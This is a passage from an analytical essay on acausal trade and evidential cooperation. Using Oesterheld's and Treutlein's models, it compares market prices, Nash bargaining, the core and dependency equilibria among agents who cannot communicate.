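The argument about Alice and Bob covers only two agents, but a mathematical extension to many agents has been available for decades. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, proposed that an outcome is acceptable only if some rescaling of the players' utilities makes it both equitable and efficient. Matveenko, in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation*, states the resulting theorem for $n$ players. An outcome is the Nash bargaining solution exactly when, for some weights $\lambda_i$, it maximizes $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i$ and makes all the weighted gains $\lambda_i x_i$ equal. Matveenko also reports that Shapley interpreted the scaling factors as a kind of price. Garrabrant (2022), in *Utilitarianism Meets Egalitarianism*, gives a similar argument that also allows some people to count more than others.

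With more than two agents, however, "the books balance" can mean two things. The competitive and Nash outcomes for the two A's and the B both maximize total utility, so they differ only in the first condition. In the competitive equilibrium, each A sells half a unit of good 1 for a quarter of a unit of good 2, which costs twice as much per unit. Everyone pays for what they receive, but the B gains twice as much as each A. The theorem for $n$ players requires everyone's gains to have the same value, a principle of equal division that doesn't follow from supply and demand.

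The Nash bargaining solution can be a competitive equilibrium, but in an unusual economy. Trockel's *A Walrasian approach to bargaining games* (1996) turns any bargaining problem into an economy with production, where the players' shares in production are the weights in the Nash product. Equal shares give the ordinary Nash bargaining solution. Trockel's *Core-equivalence for the Nash bargaining solution* (2003) proves a version of core convergence for two players. The goods are the players' utilities, and each player wants only one of them but can produce any mix of the two. As the number of copies of each player, $n$, grows, the core shrinks to the Nash bargaining solution at least as fast as $1/n$.

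In that economy, every player brings the same productive capacity, so nobody is scarce. A new player who wants the first good can produce as much of the second as anyone else. By contrast, a new A in the square-root example brings only good 1, of which there may already be too much. Core convergence therefore leads to the Nash bargaining solution only when the economy gives every player equal productive resources.

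The supply-and-demand argument ends by suggesting that Shapley values might settle how much credit each of several agents deserves. They would probably give a different result from the equal split. As Aumann notes, Nash's solution for two people is a special case of the Shapley value for games without transferable utility. For the two A's and the B, who can transfer utility by handing over goods, the Shapley value is 0.305 for each A and 0.805 for the B. The B's value is the average of what it adds if it arrives first (0), second (1) or last (1.414). As the economy grows with two A's for every B, the values approach the competitive utilities of 0.354 for each A and 0.707 for each B.

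## Endowments, goods and prices in a model of acausal trade

The core theorems describe traders who own goods and hand them over, which agents in acausal trade cannot do. To compare an acausal arrangement with a market, we must first say what would serve as endowments, goods and prices.

An agent's endowment is the resources it controls in its own region. A good is an effect in some region that a value system cares about, such as art made there or suffering prevented there. A price is the rate at which agents trade help for one value system against help for another. When the two civilizations too far apart to exchange signals make the full swap, each gives help worth 6 and receives help worth 6, which fits a price of one to one. In the arrangement that leaves them with 7 and 3, the first civilization receives 6 but gives only 3, which a price of one to one does not allow.

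No goods move between agents in acausal trade, so it only works for agents who care about what happens elsewhere. A commenter on *Universes can specialize*, an online post about acausal trade, objects that division of labour depends on moving goods to where people want them. The author agrees that the argument requires people to care about goods in other universes, and expects that many do.

Several value systems may want the same thing, which complicates the count of goods and prices. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to factory farming. Such a good would need a personal price for each value system, as in a Lindahl equilibrium, and the core might not shrink to those prices.

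The value of an effect may also depend on what happens in other regions. Treutlein mostly assumes *additive separability*, meaning that an agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions, one from each agent's action:

$$u_i(a_1, \dots, a_n) = \sum_{j} u_{i,j}(a_j).$$

Someone who wants to maximize total happiness can have an additively separable utility function, but someone who cares about average happiness cannot. Nor can someone who wants a theorem proved at least once and doesn't value a second proof. Under additive separability, a unit of utility for a value system counts the same wherever it comes from, so one price per value system is enough.

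### A cake market without a marketplace

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld describes a game called "superrational cake cutting". Three players own vanilla and strawberry cakes, and their utility is proportional to the amount of each flavour they eat. They know one another's tastes and reason in very similar ways, but they cannot communicate. Each sends one box of cake to each of the others before opening the boxes that arrive.

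| | Owns | Utility from a vanilla cake | Utility from a strawberry cake | Utility without trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 vanilla, 1 strawberry | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 2 | 3 vanilla | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 1 strawberry | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Purely causal reasoning would again lead everyone to keep what they own. Oesterheld points out that everyone would be better off if player 1 had one strawberry and two vanilla cakes, player 2 had one strawberry cake and player 3 had two vanilla cakes, giving them utilities of 5, 4 and 2. But infinitely many other divisions would also benefit everyone, and it is unclear which one a player should expect the others to aim for.

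A market would lead to only one outcome. Let a vanilla cake cost 1 and a strawberry cake cost $p$. If $p$ is between 1 and 4, players 1 and 3 want only vanilla and player 2 wants only strawberry. Player 2 has 3 to spend and there are two strawberry cakes, so the market clears when $3/p = 2$, which gives $p = 1.5$. No price outside this range clears the market.

| | Wealth | Buys | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
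| Player 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 vanilla | 5 |
| Player 2 | 3 | 2 strawberry | 8 |
| Player 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 vanilla | 1.5 |

To carry this out, players 1 and 3 each send player 2 a strawberry cake, and player 2 sends each of them one and a half vanilla cakes. If all three had worked out the same prices, they could fill their boxes without communicating.

With only three players, the core contains many outcomes besides the market one. For example, player 2 could give half a vanilla cake for player 1's strawberry cake and a whole one for player 3's. Player 2 would then have a utility of 9.5, the others would be no better off than without trade, and no coalition could improve on that. With two players of each kind, a coalition could improve on this outcome. One player 2 could get three strawberry cakes by giving 0.6 vanilla cakes to each player 1 and 1.1 to one player 3, for a utility of 12.7. All four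 would gain, and the other player 2 would have to offer better terms. In a continuum with equal numbers of each kind, Aumann's theorem leaves only the market outcome in the core.

### Weights without budgets

Oesterheld proposes a different way to choose among the divisions. All players should adopt the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum of everyone's utilities,

$$u^* = \lambda_1 u_1 + \lambda_2 u_2 + \lambda_3 u_3,$$

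and do whatever maximizes it. The weighted sum follows from a version of a theorem by John Harsanyi. It applies if the compromise never ranks one option below another that everybody likes no better. The approach has a practical advantage for agents who cannot communicate. If the individual utilities are additively separable, so is $u^*$, and an agent can maximize its part of the sum in its own region without knowing what the others are doing.

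The weights 4:3:8 come closest to reproducing the market outcome in the cake game. Each player's weight is inversely proportional to the extra utility that player could get from a little more wealth at market prices. Multiplying each player's utility per cake by the player's weight gives the following values.

| | Weight | Weighted value of a vanilla cake | Weighted value of a strawberry cake |
|---|---|---|---|
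| Player 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Player 2 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Player 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Strawberry cakes should go to player 2, as in the market, and the ratio of the highest values, 12 to 8, is the market price. But a vanilla cake is worth 8 whether player 1 or player 3 eats it, so the weighted sum is 56 however they divide the four vanilla cakes. If player 1's weight rises slightly, player 1 should get all four and player 3 nothing, and the reverse holds if it falls slightly.

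Oesterheld notes that no assignment of weights reliably benefits everyone in the cake game. Unless there is a tie, each flavour goes entirely to one player, so with two flavours and three players, at least one player gets nothing. In a market, budgets resolve the tie, because player 1 can afford 2.5 vanilla cakes and player 3 can afford 1.5. The weights contain the prices but not the rule that players receive only as much as they pay for.

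Treutlein examines ties like this one in a simpler game, where two players can each transfer utility between themselves at a rate of one to one. The target is a total of 1 for each player, and it doesn't matter who contributes what. Suppose player 1 provides 2 for player 1 and −1 for player 2, expecting player 2 to do the reverse, but player 2 provides 0.5 for each. Player 2 then ends with −0.5, which is worse than the 0 that both would get without a compromise. Treutlein proves that with additive separability, no other outcome is better for everyone than the result of such a mismatch. If the set of feasible outcomes is strictly convex, as it can be with diminishing returns, there are no ties. Treutlein therefore considers the problem unlikely in practice. In the cake game, however, everyone can gain only if there is a tie.

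Choosing the weights is harder still. *Range normalization* scales each utility function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. In the cake game, the highest value is what a player would get from eating all six cakes, which gives weights of 6:5:10. All the vanilla then goes to player 1, all the strawberry goes to player 2, and player 3 has no reason to take part. Oesterheld raises the same objection using the example of a beggar and a millionaire. If they give equal weight to each other's preferences, the millionaire devotes half his fortune to the beggar's wishes and receives little in return.

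Scaling utilities by their variance has a similar defect. In one of Treutlein's examples, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to provide 3 for player 2, and player 2 cannot help player 1. Maximizing the variance-normalized sum still requires player 1 to make the sacrifice, even though in a market player 2 would have nothing to offer in exchange.

Oesterheld prefers a compromise from which everyone expects the same gain. In the units used here, the best equal gain in the cake game is about 1.57 each, for utilities of 4.57, 4.57 and 2.57. Player 3, who contributes a single strawberry cake, gains far more from this than the 0.5 the market would give. The compromise is also outside the core, because players 1 and 2 could do better by trading only with each other. Player 1 could still get 4.57 while player 2 got 5.71, and they could share the extra. Oesterheld suggests that gains should perhaps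 be proportional to the resources that each value system invests, which moves the compromise towards a market. The two would still not match exactly, because market prices balance what agents deliver rather than what they gain.

### One rate for every region

The cake players start with finished goods. Most agents in acausal trade would start with resources they could turn into different effects, so the economy includes production, with each region as a separate producer. In an example from Treutlein, another Alice controls 10 units of a resource and another Bob controls 5. A unit used for Alice's goals adds 1 to her utility in either region. Bob's goals have diminishing returns within each region, where producing $x$ units of utility for him takes $x^2/2$ units of the resource.

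If both pursue only their own goals, the last bit of utility that Bob produces at home takes 3.16 units of the resource per unit of utility. In Alice's region, where nobody has done anything for Bob yet, the first bit takes almost none. Both can gain if Alice does a little for Bob and Bob does a little less for himself and more for Alice. Opportunities like this remain until the amount of help for Alice given up per unit of help for Bob is the same in both regions. For additively separable utilities, Treutlein proves more generally that the outcome is efficient if everyone maximizes the same weighted sum with positive weights, and that it is never efficient if agents use different weights and the sets of possible outcomes have smooth boundaries.

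Oesterheld uses this kind of reasoning to argue against weights that favour one's own values, which work like a tariff. Suppose two agents will each get to choose between $x$ for themselves and slightly more than $x$ for the other. If both give their own utility 10 percent more weight, they pass up every chance to give the other up to 10 percent more than they would get themselves.

Efficiency requires a single rate but doesn't determine its value. If $q$ is the price of a unit of Bob's utility in units of Alice's, both regions should produce $q$ units for Bob. Bob's total production is then worth $5 + q^2/2$, and he spends all of it on the $2q$ units available, which cost $2q^2$. Setting the two amounts equal gives $q \approx 1.83$.

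| | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Cost of a little more help for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 10 | 3.16 | 0 in Alice's region, 3.16 in Bob's |
| Competitive prices | 11.67 | 3.65 | 1.83 in both |
| Nash bargaining solution | 11.31 | 3.84 | 1.92 in both |

Treutlein calculates the Nash bargaining solution for this example. Like the competitive outcome, it maximizes a common weighted sum, but with slightly different weights. At competitive prices, Alice and Bob each give the other help worth 3.33. In the Nash bargaining solution, Alice gives help worth 3.69 at the going rate and receives help worth 3.15.

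### Comparative advantage between universes

Even without diminishing returns, trade is also worthwhile if regions differ in what they are good at producing. *Universes can specialize* considers this the most important source of gains. Suppose widgets and diamonds stand for things that different value systems want. Someone may want as many widgets as possible but live in a universe better suited to making diamonds, while people who want diamonds live where widgets are easy to make. By making diamonds, that person could earn credit with everyone who wants them and exchange it for widgets made elsewhere. The post predicts that if acausal trade works, our universe will be filled mostly with whatever it is comparatively best at producing.

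A region's comparative advantage depends on how much of one good it gives up to make another. *Framing Practicum*, an introduction to the concept, illustrates this with two orchards that grow apples and bananas at different trade-offs. If each shifts a little towards the fruit in which it has the advantage, they can grow more bananas in total and just as many apples. This is a gain even if no fruit moves between the orchards, provided that somebody cares about both totals.

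A universe can have a comparative advantage even if it is worse at making every good. Suppose universe 1 can make 30 widgets, 60 diamonds, or any mixture of the two, and its owner wants widgets. Universe 2 can make 20 widgets or 10 diamonds, and its owner wants diamonds. Universe 1 gives up two diamonds for each widget it makes, while universe 2 gives up only half a diamond, so universe 2 should make widgets.

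| | Widgets for owner 1 | Diamonds for owner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 30 | 10 |
| Competitive prices | 30 | 40 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 37.5 | 25 |

Universe 2 can't make enough widgets to satisfy owner 1, so universe 1 must also make some. It will make both goods only if a widget trades for exactly two diamonds. At that price owner 1 gains nothing from trading, and the whole gain goes to the owner of the less productive universe. Small countries can do well from trade with large ones for the same reason.

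*Universes can specialize* suggests that the market analogy may not be quite right. Agents might instead adopt an aggregate utility function and maximize it, in which case comparative advantage may not matter. The example suggests that it would still matter for production. Suppose a widget and a diamond count equally in the aggregate. Universe 1 should then make 60 diamonds and universe 2 should make 20 widgets, because what each should make depends on how its own trade-off compares with the common rate. But what owners receive is no longer linked to what they contribute. Owner 1 ends with 20 widgets instead of 30, despite controlling the more productive universe. If a widget counts for more than two diamonds, both universes make only widgets and owner 2 gets nothing. Both owners can gain only if a widget counts for exactly two diamonds, and then there is again a tie that the weights can't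 resolve.

The post also mentions gains from trade that fit the picture of specialized universes less well. Some people may want a whole small universe used in a particular way, or a small structure placed in many universes, and universes that are poor at everything else could meet these wants. Emery Cooper, whose comments the post quotes, expects compromise goods to matter because many value systems care about groups of complex minds, so a single society could partly satisfy several of them. Cooper also finds it plausible that universes with different laws of physics would specialize a great deal.

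### Deals made before anyone knows their position

An owner who loses from an aggregate utility function might still have agreed to it before learning which universe was theirs. *Universes can specialize* gives this as a reason to doubt the market analogy, since such deals could move power away from preferences that happen to be common in valuable universes.

In a small example from Oesterheld, two agents will each control a distant cake machine for one turn. Each can send itself one cake or send the other 1.2 cakes. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, agent 2 has the opposite taste, and neither knows yet which single flavour the machine makes. Suppose the flavours are equally likely and each agent values a cake of its less preferred flavour at 1.

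| Policy | Utility if the machine makes your favourite | Utility if it makes the other flavour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their cake | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both send cake to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| All cake goes to whoever likes it more | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

Before they know the flavour, both agents prefer the last policy. Once they learn that the machine makes vanilla, agent 1 would do better to abandon that policy. Oesterheld therefore recommends that agents commit in advance to the weights they would have chosen without the information. Decision theorists call this *updatelessness*.

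A market can produce the same outcome if the agents trade promises of cake before they know the flavour. Agent 1 then trades all its claims to vanilla for claims to strawberry. The disagreement is therefore more about when trade happens, and what each agent counts as its endowment at that point, than about markets. An agent that starts from its actual universe owns what is in it, while one that reasons from behind a veil of ignorance owns, in effect, a lottery ticket over all the positions it might have occupied.

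### Prices when nobody knows who exists

The cake players know exactly who the others are and what they own. Agents in different universes would have to guess. Treutlein models this with $n$ players, each in a separate universe, who do not know one another's types. A player of type $t$ assigns probability $p(t' \mid t)$ to any other player's being of type $t'$. If every player of type $t'$ provides utility $\alpha_{t',t}$ to every player of type $t$, the expected utility of a type $t$ player is

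$$EU_t = \alpha_{t,t} + (n-1) \sum_{t'} p(t' \mid t)\, \alpha_{t',t}.$$

The first term is what the player does for itself at home. When $n$ is large and there are only a few types, this term hardly matters, because almost all of a player's utility comes from the other universes. A compromise then benefits type $t$ if

$$\sum_{t' \ne t} p(t' \mid t) \times (\text{gain from type } t') \;\ge\; p(t \mid t) \times (\text{loss from type } t\text{'s own concessions}).$$

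The player also counts the concessions of everyone else of its own type, since they would make the same ones. Help from another type counts in proportion to the probability of meeting that type. A type that can do little for others is therefore as poor a trading partner as a type that others consider rare. Treutlein shows that the same probabilities can account for doubt about whether a type would cooperate at all.

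A type's frequency acts like wealth. Suppose everyone believes that three quarters of the universes belong to type 1 and one quarter to type 2. Each universe has the same resources, and the utility a type gets from a universe is the square root of the share of resources spent on its values there. Total utility is scaled so that a type gets 1 if every universe is devoted to its values.

| | Share of every universe spent on type 1 | Type 1's utility | Type 2's utility |
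|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | All or nothing, depending on the owner | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Competitive prices | 75% | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Nash bargaining solution, weighted by how common each type is | 85% | 0.92 | 0.39 |

Treutlein calculates the last row. At competitive prices, each value system's share of every universe equals the share of universes it controls. The rare type doubles its utility because it values a small part of each of many universes more than all of a few. A unit of help for type 2 trades for 0.58 units of help for type 1, since fewer agents are asking for it.

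An agent can't get better terms of trade by being unusual. *Acausal trade*, part of a series of posts, points out that distant agents know about a particular agent only through their statistical picture of what the universe contains. If its values are rare, it can't tell them that it exists and that they should trade more with it. Its purchasing power depends on how many agents like it the others expect to exist, even though it is certain of its own existence.

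So far both types have had the same beliefs, but an agent may take its own values as evidence that those values are common. Treutlein studies two types in symmetric positions, where each believes that a given other player is more likely to share its values. The calculations use the Nash bargaining solution, and equal prices give the same result because of the symmetry. The table shows gains relative to no cooperation, and the logarithmic case assumes a billion units of resources per universe.

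| Probability of the other type | Resources spent on the other type, square-root utility | Gain | Resources spent on the other type, logarithmic utility | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% | 50% | 93% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% | 25% | 30% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% | 10% | 9.4% |

With square-root utility, the gains from trade fall roughly with the square of the other type's probability, because each agent expects to meet that type less often and each member of that type also spends less on helping. With logarithmic utility, the gains fall much more slowly, because the first resources spent on a value system are so valuable that agents keep helping even a type they consider unlikely.

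Disagreement can also increase the gains from trade. *Universes can specialize* lists different beliefs about which universes exist as a possible source of gains. In the square-root model, if both types thought that three quarters of the other players belonged to the *other* type, the gain would be 216 percent, because each would expect to receive a lot of help and lose little from its own type's concessions. Treutlein finds the opposite pattern more plausible.

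These results assume a common prior, meaning that all players hold the same beliefs before learning their own type. Treutlein warns that dropping this assumption could reduce the gains further or break the analysis completely. The model also requires many players of each type. If there are about as many types as players, a player's expected number of partners of any given type stays small however large the universe is, and its own region matters again. With one price per value system, the number of goods would then grow as fast as the number of traders, a case that the core theorems for large markets generally don't cover.

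## Whether agents who cannot communicate would reach market prices

Core convergence depends on traders being able to leave, as when two A's leave with one B in the square-root example. Agents in acausal trade cannot make offers, and they would never observe that a partner had left. The theorems of Debreu and Scarf and of Aumann therefore don't apply directly, so an answer has to combine published models with inferences from them.

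### Leaving without a word

Agents who cannot communicate might be able to predict each other instead. *Universes can specialize* suggests that civilizations with mature technology would simulate others and cooperate only with those who cooperate. An agent that held out for too much would lose the others' help once they predicted its demands. Game theorists have studied a simple version, in which the players of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma submit programs that can read each other's text. If one player's program cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else, the other player can do no better than to submit the same program. Agents that simulate each other risk an endless chain of simulations within simulations, but they can avoid this by proving things about each other instead. In principle, such agents could also work out which groups would gain by leaving,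 and act as if those groups had left.

In ECL, agents rely on correlation. An agent could ask what it would learn about the others if it dropped the compromise among everyone and adopted one among a smaller group. Treutlein thinks agents might well do this and that ECL is really a coalitional game. If the full compromise is unstable, the agents face what Treutlein calls a difficult coalition-finding problem.

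Correlation works badly when a coalition has to include some identical agents and leave out others. At $t = 0.49$ in the square-root example, 14 A's and 13 B's can block. If a whole population with equal numbers of each type formed coalitions in these proportions, one B in 14 would have no partner. B's who all decide alike can therefore only choose a lottery with a 13/14 chance of about 0.51 and a 1/14 chance of nothing. Its expected value of 0.474 is less than the 0.51 they already have, so they will not join. This is an inference, but it follows directly from the assumption ECL relies on.

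Small coalitions also have trouble getting the right number of members. In a puzzle that Oesterheld adapts from Douglas Hofstadter, 20 people receive a letter, and those who reply win a prize only if exactly five people reply. Identical reasoners do best if each replies with probability 1/4, which succeeds about 20 percent of the time. If the letters were numbered, they could settle on the first five.

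Even a modest risk of failure protects a wide range of deals. Suppose that agents who switch to a smaller compromise get nothing unless everyone they need switches too, which happens with probability $q$. A coalition of $a$ A's and $b$ B's raises its total utility from $at + b(1-t)$ to $\sqrt{ab}$. The best ratio of A's to B's is $(1-t)/t$, and if the members share the gains in proportion to what they had, switching pays only if

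$$q > 2\sqrt{t(1-t)}.$$

| Chance that everyone needed also switches | Values of $t$ that survive in a very large population |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 only |
| 99% | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.28 to 0.72 |
| 50% | 0.07 to 0.93 |

Adding more agents does not narrow these ranges. However, the calculation assumes that the compromise among everyone is certain to work. A small group of similar agents may prefer their own compromise even to market terms if they can predict one another better than they can predict everyone else.

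### What the outsiders do

In ECL, unlike in an exchange economy, the members of a coalition also care about what happens in the outsiders' regions. Treutlein's definition of the core therefore includes an assumption about what outsiders do. With additively separable utilities, a member $i$ of coalition $S$ can count on

$$\sum_{j \in S} y_{j,i} + \sum_{k \notin S} A_{k,i},$$

where $y_{j,i}$ is the utility that member $j$ agrees to provide and $A_{k,i}$ is what outsider $k$ would provide. The coalition blocks a compromise if its members can choose their own contributions so that all of them gain.

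Whether any stable compromise exists can depend on the assumption about $A$. In one of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 each have a private goal and share another. Player 3 benefits when they pursue their private goals.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pursue their own goals | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Players 1 and 2 pursue their common goal | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| A compromise among all three | 6 | 6 | 17 |

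Players 1 and 2 can secure 8 each by cooperating. If outsiders pursue only their own goals, player 3 can secure 15. No arrangement gives the three players 8, 8 and 15, so the core is empty. But it seems odd for player 3 to count on 15, since the other two have good reason to cooperate with each other. If outsiders can compromise with each other, player 3 can count on only 5, and the outcome $(8, 8, 5)$ is in the core.

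Treutlein proves that, with additively separable utilities, the core is never empty if each coalition expects outsiders to choose whichever efficient compromise among themselves is worst for the coalition. This assumption excludes pure threats. Allowing them can only enlarge the core, because leaving becomes more dangerous. Agents would therefore have to agree on what happens to those who leave before asking whether large numbers of agents shrink the core, and they have no experience of anyone leaving.

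### Would rival suppliers undercut one another?

The most direct argument for market prices is a remark in *Universes can specialize*. Suppose Alice, who is far away, wants a particular QR code to exist somewhere in your universe. Other people in your universe could make it too, so competition would drive the price down to the cost of production, however badly she wants it.

Related advice is to stop looking for individual partners and produce whatever the acausal economy as a whole would reward, since many civilizations may then reward you at once. A price-taker in an ordinary market behaves this way. The advice is sensible if going rates exist, but it doesn't explain how they arise, which was Edgeworth's question.

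The QR code argument does offer an explanation, but it assumes that suppliers choose independently. Suppose two suppliers could each make the code at negligible cost, and Alice would give up to 100 for it. If both hold out for 100, they share the order and expect 50 each. If only one undercuts, that supplier gets almost 100 and the other gets nothing. If both undercut, the price falls to cost and neither gains. A supplier that reasons causally will undercut. A supplier that treats its own choice as evidence will hold out if

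$$P(\text{rival holds out} \mid \text{I hold out}) > 2 \, P(\text{rival holds out} \mid \text{I undercut}).$$

For example, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, holding out is worth 45 and undercutting is worth 30. With $k$ suppliers, the factor of 2 becomes $k$. The suppliers face a prisoner's dilemma, and the reasoning that leads agents to cooperate across universes can also lead them to form a cartel. I have not seen this objection in the literature on ECL, but it seems to me the most serious one against the competition argument.

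The best reply is that a single independent rival can break the cartel if it can fill the whole order. Acausal trade through mutual prediction might provide such rivals, because Alice may be able to predict a supplier accurately even if it reasons differently from the others. ECL works only among agents whose decisions correlate. *Universes can specialize* sets aside the distinction between acausal trade and ECL, but the distinction matters here because competition is more plausible when agents can predict one another without resembling one another.

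### One compromise for everyone

Under Oesterheld's single weighted sum of utilities, what agents receive need not match what they give, as in the cake example. Oesterheld also argues that superrational cooperation requires no reciprocity at all, so an agent's help need not be given in exchange for anything.

In one of Oesterheld's thought experiments, a long line of people each choose between keeping 2 dollars and giving 5 dollars to the next person. They reason alike and do not know their places in line. Nobody can repay the person who helped them, but anyone who gives has reason to think that the person before them gives too, and so expects 5 dollars instead of 2. The first person gives 5 dollars and receives nothing, and the last receives 5 dollars but has no one to give to.

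Oesterheld warns that if we find a clever reason to exclude some agents from the compromise, this is evidence that others will find clever reasons to exclude us. The warning is also an argument against blocking, because traders in the market for A's and B's improve their terms by excluding people. Agents who accept it would therefore give up the mechanism behind core convergence.

But the argument is much weaker for agents who know their position. If the people in line know their places, the first knows they have no predecessor and so keeps the money. The second can foresee this and keeps the money too, and so on down the line. Oesterheld again answers that they should commit before they learn their places.

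In the two-to-one example, an agent that doesn't yet know whether it will be one of the two A's or the B expects a utility of 0.471 under both the market and the equal split. It has no reason to prefer the market, and any aversion to risk would make it prefer the equal split. Once it learns that it is the B, it can expect 0.707 from the market, so budgets matter to agents who already know what they own.

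### The Nash bargaining solution as a focal point

Treutlein argues that an agent's choice of compromise is evidence about what distant agents choose only if the rule is simple enough for them to think of independently. The Nash bargaining solution has a short formula and several independent derivations, so Treutlein expects many civilizations to discover it early. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which makes each player's gain proportional to the most that player could hope for, needs more contrived axioms when there are many players. Treutlein describes the step from "we chose this rule" to "they probably chose it too" as a judgement of psychological plausibility, without a formal model behind it.

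Competitive equilibrium could be a focal point for the same reasons. Any civilization with markets would probably have a theory of prices, and in large economies no coalition can block the competitive outcome, whereas some coalition can often block the Nash solution. But agents using competitive prices must agree on what counts as a good and who owns it, and some economies have several equilibria. The Nash solution needs only the set of feasible utilities and a disagreement point.

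Identifying the disagreement point, which is the outcome without trade, is a separate problem. *Acausal trade naturally results in the Nash bargaining solution*, the post that contains the supply-and-demand argument about Alice and Bob, leaves it open. Using a Nash equilibrium gives odd results in some games, while assuming the worst the other side could do turns acausal trade into acausal blackmail.

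Treutlein gives an example where blackmail benefits the blackmailer. Two players get 3 each if they do not cooperate. Player 2 could instead threaten an action that would lower player 2's own payoff by 1 and player 1's by 6. Nash bargaining from that threat gives player 1 a payoff of 2.5 and player 2 a payoff of 4.75, so player 1 does worse than without any compromise. Treutlein doubts that threats should count in ECL, where nobody can issue one, but does not consider the question settled.

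### What rationality leaves open

Perhaps only one of these proposals is consistent with rational choice. Game theorists usually test this by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action. In ECL with additively separable utilities, everyone ignores everyone else's goals in a Nash equilibrium, because choices have no causal effect on distant agents.

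Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, proposed an alternative that allows for correlated choices. Let $p$ be a probability distribution over all combinations of actions. It is a *dependency equilibrium* if, for every player $i$ and every action $a_i$ that has positive probability,

$$E_p[u_i \mid a_i] \ge E_p[u_i \mid a_i'] \quad \text{for every other action } a_i'.$$

In a dependency equilibrium, each player does as well as possible, given what each action would indicate about the others. (Probabilities conditional on an action with probability zero are undefined, so the full definition uses a sequence of distributions that give every action a positive probability and approach the equilibrium distribution $p$.) In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium, although mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

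Spohn put the idea aside for many years because dependency equilibria "seem to be causal nonsense", in that each player's action appears to depend on the other's. Spohn later answered that the dependence can come from a common cause of both decisions. For ECL, Treutlein points instead to the similarity of the agents' reasoning, which requires no shared past. The mathematics is still developing, and *Dependency equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) proposes three alternative definitions and gives a sufficient condition for an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes.

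There are far too many dependency equilibria to settle our question. Spohn proved that in two-player games, any combination of definite actions is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. Treutlein extended this to many players who are uncertain about one another. Economists call such results *folk theorems*.

For example, suppose the first of two civilizations gives one unit and the second gives both of its units, for payoffs of 7 and 3. This is a dependency equilibrium if each believes that departing from its own part would mean that the other gives nothing. The second civilization then expects at most 2 if it departs, so it accepts 3. The same kind of belief supports the equal swap and every division in between.

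In the square-root example, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to keep their goods, which gives everyone zero. The folk theorem therefore allows every share $t$ from 0 to 1, whether there is one trader of each type or a billion. It also allows the equal split in the two-to-one example, even though that split is outside the core. Treutlein shows that even the outcome of the blackmail example is a dependency equilibrium.

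In this theory, a larger population makes cooperation worthwhile but does not determine its terms. Treutlein describes a game with two equally likely types of agent, where cooperating gives 2 to everyone and favoring one's own type gives 3 to that type and nothing to the other. With one other player, an agent can expect at most 4 from cooperating and at least 4.5 from favoring its own type. With ten other players, the figures are 22 and 18 if everyone makes the same choice.

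Treutlein shows, however, that only Nash equilibria remain if the players' choices are independent. The correlations between choices therefore determine whether agents cooperate and on what terms. Treutlein adds that agents cannot first work out the correlations and then choose, because each agent's way of choosing influences what the others infer. An agent that commits to a tough policy may change what the others expect of it, so something like bargaining power can return without any bargaining.

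The strongest reply in favor of market prices is that the folk theorem requires only that agents' beliefs be consistent. It allows agents to believe that everyone will abandon them if they try anything new, even when a smaller group could clearly do better. Agents who can predict one another well might reject such beliefs, which would return them to the core. To reach market prices, they would then also need the conditions that make the core shrink.

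### When many agents share a goal

Replicated economies contain many copies of each trader, and the copies compete because each wants goods for itself. Agents in ECL who have the same values usually want the same thing to happen everywhere, so they lack this reason to compete, and the convergence result does not carry over to them.

Suppose there are three civilizations of each kind, and again each of the first kind gives one of its two units while each of the second kind gives both. Two of the first kind and three of the second could leave and make a full swap among themselves. The remaining civilization of the first kind would keep its two units for its own goals.

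| | First kind, before | First kind, after | Second kind, before | Second kind, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each wants help only for itself | 7 | 9 for each that leaves | 3 | 4 |
| All of one kind share the same goal | 21 in total | 20 in total | 9 in total | 12 in total |

In the first row, every member of the coalition gains, and the civilization left behind loses as a result. In the second row, the members of the first kind care just as much about what their goal loses when one of their kind has no partner, so they compare 20 with 21 and stay.

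The same reasoning covers any number of agents with two shared goals. To improve on an efficient arrangement that benefits both goals, a coalition with members of both kinds would have to advance both goals further. It can't, because the whole population could have carried out the coalition's plan along with whatever the outsiders do, so the original arrangement would not have been efficient. A coalition of one kind can do no better than isolation if the others then stop helping it. So every efficient arrangement that is better than isolation for both goals stays in the core, even with a billion agents of each kind. This is an inference from the definitions and not a published theorem, but Treutlein's model with types has the required property, since what an agent provides depends only on the recipient's type.

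With more than two goals, coalitions can still matter, as in the example where players 1 and 2 leave player 3 out. But some of the agents with a given set of goals can never achieve more than all of those agents together, so the number of goals matters, not the number of agents. An enormous population with three goals can therefore behave like a negotiation among three parties.

Agents may share one goal while differing in the rest. In February 2026, Forethought described a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person can use their galaxy either to simulate themselves or to create a good that everyone values, but only a thousandth as much per unit as simulations of themselves. If they all create the shared good, each gets a million galaxies' worth of it and is a thousand times better off. With ordinary trade, however, they face the free-rider problem.

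Forethought argues that ECL removes this problem, because an agent that keeps its resources learns that correlated agents are keeping theirs. The gain from contributing depends on the ratio

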